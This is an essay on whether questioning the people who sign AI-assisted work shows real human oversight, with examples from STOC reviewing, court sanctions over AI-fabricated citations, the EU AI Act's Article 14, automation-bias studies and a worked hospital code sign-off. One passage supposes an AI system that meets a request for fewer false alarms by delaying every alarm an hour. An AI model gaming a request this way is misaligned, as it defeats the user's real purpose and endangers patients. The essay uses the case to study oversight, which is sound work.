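The rules leave reviewers a lot of discretion. The STOC call for papers describes the written submission as the primary object of review, which is hard to reconcile with reviewers' power to reject a paper for a poor talk. Two reviewers who agree about a paper could therefore reach opposite decisions. It is too early to know how reviewers have used this power, because authors will not get their results until February 2027.

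In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on his blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow expects the video to check that at least one author understands the paper. A paper with four authors could therefore pass even if three of them understand very little of it. He also thinks that faking an author's video with AI would be too expensive for now, and that viewers could easily spot a script written by AI. His claim about scripts seems optimistic, since an author can rehearse one until it sounds natural. Fortnow worries that judging papers by their videos will hurt non-native English speakers and could make unconscious bias worse. The evidence from oral examinations suggests that he is right to worry, especially about borderline papers.

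A reviewer who has doubts after watching a video could settle many of them in a ten-minute call. If the committee had doubts about 5 per cent of the papers, it would need 83 calls, or about 14 hours in total. The calls would let reviewers ask follow-up questions, which a recording doesn't allow, and would take a small fraction of the time needed to watch every video.

University departments assess far fewer people when they hire, so they have time for longer conversations. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, quotes a statement by a group of theory faculty on hiring in the age of AI. They recommend that committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, plus any number of earlier ones, and test more thoroughly than before whether the candidate understands them. They suggest longer mathematical interviews or a "chalk talk", in which the candidate explains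 the work at a blackboard and the audience can interrupt.

The two recommendations work well together. If a committee counts 20 recent papers but asks about three, the candidate may not understand the other 17. Counting only three recent papers lets the committee ask about all of them and gives candidates less reason to produce papers they can't explain.

Other sources of evidence are getting weaker. Theoretical computer scientists usually list authors alphabetically, so the order of names doesn't show who did what. Fortnow expects that once departments start judging people by their AI disclosures, authors will word the disclosures carefully, perhaps misleadingly. He also thinks many recommendation letters now appear to be AI-generated. He suggests that an AI interviewer could check how well candidates understand their research and what part they played in it, but suspects departments would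 be uneasy about using one.

The statement is only a recommendation. A chalk talk has the usual weaknesses of an oral examination, so departments would benefit from agreeing on some questions beforehand and having two people judge the answers separately.

### Questions in court

Courts question expert witnesses and lawyers about their work, as well as defendants about their guilty pleas. *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 case in Saratoga County, New York, was a dispute over how a trustee had managed a family trust. An expert witness had calculated what the trust lost because the trustee kept a property in the Bahamas instead of selling it and investing the money. He had used Microsoft Copilot, an AI chatbot, to cross-check his figures.

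When questioned, the expert could not recall what he had typed into Copilot, say which sources it had used, or explain how it produced its answers. The court then tried a similar calculation on three of its own computers. It asked Copilot what $250,000 invested in a particular fund in 2004 would have been worth in 2021, and got three different answers, between about $948,000 and $951,000. The differences were only about 0.3 per cent, but the court thought that any variation cast doubt on Copilot as a source of evidence. It held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that such evidence should first go through a hearing on whether experts generally accept the method.

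The questioning exposed a gap, because nobody could repeat the expert's cross-check without knowing what he had asked the chatbot. But it was weak evidence about whether he understood his own calculation, since someone can understand a calculation and still forget what they typed into a chatbot months earlier. Almost nobody can explain in detail how a language model arrives at a particular number, so asking about that would not distinguish good experts from bad ones. Questions about the calculation, such as how taxes and fees would change the result, would have been a better test. The court also objected to his damages figures for reasons unrelated to AI.

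Lawyers have faced similar questions about their own filings. In *Coomer v. Lindell*, a defamation case in Colorado, a brief for the defendant contained nearly 30 defective citations, including some to cases that did not exist. At a hearing in April 2025, Judge Nina Wang asked one of the defendant's lawyers to explain them. According to her order, he repeatedly gave no explanation or suggested that the document was a draft. He did not admit that he had used generative AI until she asked him directly, and he then said he had not checked the citations afterwards. She later fined him and a colleague $3,000 each.

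A direct question worked here where more open ones had failed. It concerned a simple fact that the lawyer was sure to know, and lying to a judge could have had far worse consequences for him than the fine. Asking "Do you understand this brief?" would have been less useful, since he could sincerely have said yes.

In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a 2025 case in Alabama, a lawyer signed and filed two motions without checking citations that a colleague had added from ChatGPT. Some of the cited cases were invented. Judge Anna Manasco disqualified both lawyers and a third from the case. The signer had drafted much of the legal argument and may well have understood it, so a questioner who asked only about the argument could have missed the invented cases.

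These cases show that questioning can reveal a signer's lack of understanding, but not how often it fails to. In both lawyers' cases, somebody had found false citations before the judge asked any questions. A lawyer who signs an AI-written brief that cites real cases but misstates them is much less likely to face a hearing. When a lawyer bluffs successfully, the judge has no reason to write an order about it.

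Suppose 1,000 lawyers sign briefs they don't understand. Judges question only the 50 whose briefs contain obvious errors, and expose 45 of them, so questioning seems to work 90 per cent of the time. But the other 950 lawyers were careful enough to avoid obvious errors, and may also be better at answering questions. If judges questioned them too and exposed only half, the overall rate would be 52 per cent.

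Professional boards have the same problem if they question engineers only after a complaint. Florida's board could choose sealed reports at random and question the engineers who signed them. This would give a much better estimate of how many engineers can't explain their work, although it would still miss those who bluffed well.

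## What the evidence means for meaningful human control

People began to demand "meaningful human control" in the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. The campaign group Article 36 argued that humans, not computers, should stay in control of decisions about lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. Many governments and scholars agreed, but neither policymakers nor engineers had a detailed account of what the phrase required.

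Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offered an account of meaningful human control that they hoped would also apply outside the military. They argue that having a person "in the loop" isn't enough. An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but may have neither the information nor the options to change what happens. Someone who signs every document an AI system produces may be in a similar position.

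### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control. One, which they call "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts those reasons depend on. One can check this by asking what the system would do if the reasons or facts were different. They give the example of an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly but was detecting snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

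The other condition, "tracing", requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and how it might affect the world. The same person must be in a position to understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write of "understanding and endorsing", so they require more than technical knowledge. The person need not be present when the system acts. A drunk driver's responsibility for a crash traces back to the decision to drink, and a commander's responsibility for what a weapon does may trace back to the decision to deploy it.

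Suppose a hospital has an AI system rewrite the program that sounds an alarm when a vaccine refrigerator gets too warm. An engineer has to sign the change before the hospital installs it. A colleague can ask her what the new program does when a sensor stops sending readings, and her answer is evidence of whether she understands the change's effects. Asking her who is responsible if the vaccine spoils is less useful, because she knows the expected answer.

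Her answers are also poor evidence of tracking, because tracking depends on how the program behaves. Someone has to warm up a sensor and see whether the alarm sounds. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that tracking can succeed for a person's immediate aims and fail for their larger ones. If the engineer asks for a program that sends fewer false alarms, the AI system might make the program wait an hour before sending any alarm. That would do what she asked but defeat the alarm's purpose.

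Questioning several people can reveal a gap that questioning one would miss. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its commanders are responsible for using it properly, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets the tracing condition, because it requires the same person to understand the weapon and accept responsibility for its use.

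Even an engineer who passes every question may be unable to control the program. She might know that the alarm fails when the hospital's network is down, but have only ten minutes to review the change, or have a manager who can install it without her signature. Or she might have the time and the authority but not want to be the person who delays the project. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want people who are both able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes. To find out whether the engineer is both, the hospital would have to look at her workload, its own rules, and what happened the last time somebody refused to sign.

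Some researchers have begun to apply these conditions to written work. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) proposes that people who write philosophy with AI help log each decision and their reasons for it, so that readers can check whether the author understood and endorsed the result. A log has the advantage of being written as the decisions are made. But an AI system can write the reasons in a log too, so readers would still benefit from asking the author about a few of them.

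### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in hiring and policing. Most tools for drafting reports or code probably fall outside that category. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the oversight rule, requires the company that supplies a high-risk system to enable overseers to do five things. The table suggests how far questioning could show that overseers can do each one.

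| What overseers must be able to do | What questioning could show | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it | Whether they can predict when it will fail | Records of faults they noticed |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Whether they know about the tendency | Their results on cases where the system is wrong |
| Interpret its output correctly | Whether they can explain an output they haven't seen before | Comparison with an expert's interpretation |
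| Decide not to use it, or override it | Whether they know when they should | Written authority, and records of past overrides |
| Stop it safely | Whether they know the procedure | A drill |

Questioning is most useful for the first and third rows. Even there, it would give only indirect evidence that the supplier had complied, because Article 14 requires the supplier to enable oversight and doesn't require overseers to pass a test. But if several trained overseers can't interpret the output, the supplier's design or instructions may be at fault. According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, the organisation using the system is separately responsible for overseers' competence, training, authority and support.

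For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The reliability studies of oral examinations also support having at least two people judge separately.

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set its starting date at 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. The delay was partly because technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one had been published, on quality management. Companies therefore have no official standard for showing that human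 oversight works.

The new regulation also weakened a duty to ensure that staff know enough about AI. Organisations now have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. A record of training sessions could show that they took such measures, but it would take some kind of test to show that staff had learned anything.

### Reviews that were only symbolic

European data protection law already restricts significant decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing. Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and argued that staff in Kraków had investigated each case after the software flagged it. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected this defence in April 2023. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports that the court considered the reviews only a symbolic act.

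The court had little evidence that the reviewers ever changed anything. WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that nobody had heard the drivers' side, and that there were no examples of staff talking to a suspended driver and then deciding whether to make the suspension permanent. Uber might have helped its case by having the reviewers explain what they had looked at and what would have led them to clear a driver. But a list of drivers they had cleared would have been more persuasive, because it would have shown that their reviews could change the outcome.

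A low rate of disagreement doesn't prove that a review is symbolic, because a careful reviewer will almost always agree with a system that is right 99 per cent of the time. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the sensible position that Britain's data protection regulator took that year. The regulator was concerned about reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and also can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output. If an audit finds that an AI system was wrong in 20 of 400 cases, a reviewer who approved all 400 missed all 20 errors.

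California's privacy rules come closer to describing what a questioner could check. According to the law firm Kegler Brown, a human reviewer must know how to interpret the technology's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Questions can test whether the reviewer can interpret the output and, to some extent, whether they analysed a particular case. Questions can't establish whether the reviewer has authority, because a reviewer may sincerely believe they can change a decision and only find out otherwise when they try.

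Organisations can also be wrong about whether people are meaningfully involved in their decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that many British employers said their recruitment software only supported human decisions, but the regulator often found no meaningful human involvement.

### Pausing the simulation

Psychologists have long questioned people who supervise machines, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. Mica Endsley developed a method in which the researcher freezes a simulation at an unexpected moment, blanks the screens and asks the operator what is happening. A controller might have to say where each aircraft is, which two are on conflicting paths, and where they will be in a few minutes. The researcher then compares the answers with the simulator's record. The questions measure what psychologists call "situation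 awareness".

The researcher using this method knows the right answers, which avoids one of the main problems with questioning signers. If situation awareness strongly predicted operators' performance, that would be a reason to expect signers who answer well to oversee well.

The link between situation awareness and performance is usually weak. Bakdash (2021) combined 678 results from 77 papers, covering Endsley's method and others, and found an average correlation of 0.26. If both follow a bell curve, someone with above-average awareness has about a 58 per cent chance of performing above average, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. Individual correlations could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60, so awareness may matter a good deal in some tasks and not at all in others.

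Researchers disagree about the strength of the link. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (2020), Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues argue that an earlier review by Endsley exaggerated it by selecting statistically significant results. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which covers 87 studies, describes the association as moderate. Even if the association is moderate, many operators would know what was happening and still perform badly, perhaps because they were slow, overloaded or unlucky.

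A signer's task is different because a report doesn't change while someone reads it. The programming experiment by Oertel and colleagues is closer to that task, and it suggests that knowing a piece of work helps people catch its errors, although part of the advantage came from memory. Nobody seems to have published a study in which researchers questioned signers about AI-assisted work and then measured which of them caught its errors.

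### Experts who follow wrong advice

People can also know a subject well and still accept bad advice about it. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made some of them wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 46 per cent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to about 20 per cent.

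Part of each gap exists because correct suggestions helped. But expertise reduced over-reliance on the AI system without preventing it. The experienced radiologists would presumably have passed an oral examination on mammograms, and they still got more than half of these cases wrong.

Knowing about over-reliance may not prevent it either. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's awareness requirement is hard to enforce, and that the Act does too little about causes in the system's design and the setting where people use it. A radiologist with 200 scans to read before lunch will probably follow more bad suggestions than one with 20, even if both can define over-reliance well.

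### A worked sign-off check

The hospital's alarm program is a reasonable test of whether questioning could work in practice. Suppose the AI system's change is 20,000 lines long. Nobody can ask about every line, so the hospital first lists the decisions in the change, such as how often to read each sensor and how long a refrigerator may stay warm before the alarm sounds. An AI system can draft this list, but someone who knows the old program should add to it, because an AI system that overlooked a problem in the code may also leave it off the list.

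Say the list has 60 decisions, and mistakes in five of them could stop an alarm from reaching staff. The engineer should have to answer questions about all five, plus eight drawn at random from the other 55. If she doesn't understand 11 of those 55, the random draw has about an 85 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If she doesn't understand only two, the chance is 27 per cent. The random draw is therefore likely to catch an engineer who skimmed the change but will probably miss an isolated gap, so the hospital shouldn't rely on it for the five critical decisions.

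Two colleagues who know the system and have no stake in the deadline should question her about different decisions and judge her answers separately.

The best questions require predictions that the questioners can check. For example, they might ask the engineer what the program will do if a sensor sends no data for ten minutes. After she answers, they unplug a sensor on a test system and watch. As in Endsley's simulations, the right answer doesn't depend on what the questioners know. They can then ask why the program waits five minutes and not one, and what would go wrong if it didn't wait at all. The engineer should have the code in front of her but no AI assistant.

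To learn whether the signer endorses the change, the questioners should first ask what would have made her refuse to sign, and only then ask her to defend anything.

An engineer shouldn't fail because of one bad answer. If she understands everything but answers badly 5 per cent of the time, through nerves or a badly worded question, she has a 49 per cent chance of at least one bad answer in 13 questions. Asking a second question about the same decision after a bad answer, and failing her only if she answers both badly, would reduce her chance of failing to about 3 per cent if the two mistakes were independent. Nerves would affect both answers, so the true figure is probably higher.

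The hospital could also test directly whether she catches errors. A colleague would give her a copy of the change to review with three planted faults in it, then make sure that none of them reaches the real program. The hospital would learn little about one engineer from three faults. Over 20 changes, though, it would learn how many of 60 planted faults its engineers found, and could roughly estimate how many real ones they miss. That estimate would be too low if engineers looked harder because they expected planted faults. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a study of partially automated driving, similarly combines drivers' reports with measures of their behaviour.

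For a change like this, questioning should come before approval, because the vaccine may already have spoiled by the time the hospital finds out that nobody understood the alarm. For routine changes that are easy to reverse, the hospital could question a random sample of signers after approval. This wouldn't delay work, and it would show how often people sign things they can't explain. Either way, engineers should know that questions are coming, but not which decisions they will cover.

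If the engineer fails, the hospital doesn't install the change. She can study it and answer new questions from a different colleague, or the hospital can split it into smaller changes or find another signer. None of this needs to involve discipline. If she feared for her job, she would have good reason to hide what she doesn't understand, and the hospital mostly needs her to admit it.

### More output than anyone can ask about

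This check takes a lot of staff time. At three minutes for each of 13 decisions, the conversations take 39 minutes of the engineer's time and another 39 minutes of her colleagues' time. If each colleague also needs an hour to prepare, the total is about 3.3 hours. A company whose AI systems produced 100 such changes a week would need 330 hours, or more than eight people working full time. As AI systems get faster, the number of changes will grow, but people won't have more hours in the week to check them.

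Random checks help with part of this problem. Suppose the company questions signers about one change in ten. Someone who signs 20 changes in a month without reading them has an 88 per cent chance of being questioned at least once. That may persuade most people to read what they sign. But if someone still signs without reading, nine out of ten of those changes go through without questions, so random checks are not a safe way to handle changes that could kill someone.

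The company could use AI examiners, as Bar-Ilan University does, to ask about everything at low cost. But nobody has yet shown that these examiners pass the right people. A company that let one decide whether its engineers were in control would also have another automated system to oversee.

For the most dangerous changes, it seems better to let questioning limit output. If the company can properly question signers about 20 dangerous changes a week, it should install no more than 20. Competitors who skip the check will move faster, but a company that installs 100 changes when it can understand only 20 has given up control of the other 80, even if all 100 are signed. STOC made a similar choice when it limited authors to five papers each.

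### Learning to pass

Signers who expect questions will prepare for them. Employers usually want that, but it is a problem when preparation replaces understanding. Random selection and asking for predictions on a test system make memorised answers less useful, but an engineer can still learn how a program behaves without considering whether it should behave that way. Planted faults are harder to prepare for, although an engineer could have a second AI system look for them. That might well make the program safer, but the hospital would be relying on the second system and would learn little about what the engineer understands.

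The hospital should therefore compare engineers' results on the check with what happens later. If engineers who pass easily approve as many faulty changes as those who barely pass, the check isn't measuring anything useful for oversight and the hospital should change it. The weak average correlation for situation awareness gives good reason to expect that this will sometimes happen.

### Who gets the blame

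More troubling, questioning may work mainly as a way to blame people. A hospital could give an engineer two hours to review 20,000 lines of code, question her, and file the result. Either result would protect the managers who set the deadline and bought the AI system, because they could call her careless if she failed, or say she had claimed to understand the alarm if she passed and it later broke.

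*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight*, a 2022 paper by Ben Green, proposes shifting oversight from individuals to institutions, according to *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*. An institution would have to justify its use of an AI system and evaluate it, subject to democratic review and approval. This puts the burden on people who can decide whether to use the system at all, a decision in which an engineer questioned about the alarm program has usually had no say.

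However, institutional review can't replace the engineer's understanding. A committee that approves the use of AI for hospital software won't know what this particular program does when a sensor fails. Someone needs to know that, and questioning is a reasonable way to check that someone does.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also argue that tracing is about more than finding someone to blame after an accident. In their example, a pilot who relies on an automatic collision-avoidance system should check before flying that the aircraft will let them do what they ought to do, but depends on engineers, inspectors and mechanics for that check. If one of those people failed, responsibility for a crash may lie with that person. They add that designers are obliged not to make the pilot's check unduly difficult.

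For the hospital, this means recording, along with the result of the check, how long the engineer had, how many other changes she was reviewing, and whether the hospital upheld any refusal to sign in the past year. If one engineer in ten fails, the hospital may need to train that engineer. If six in ten fail after being given two hours each, the hospital should change the schedule and direct the next round of questions to whoever set it.
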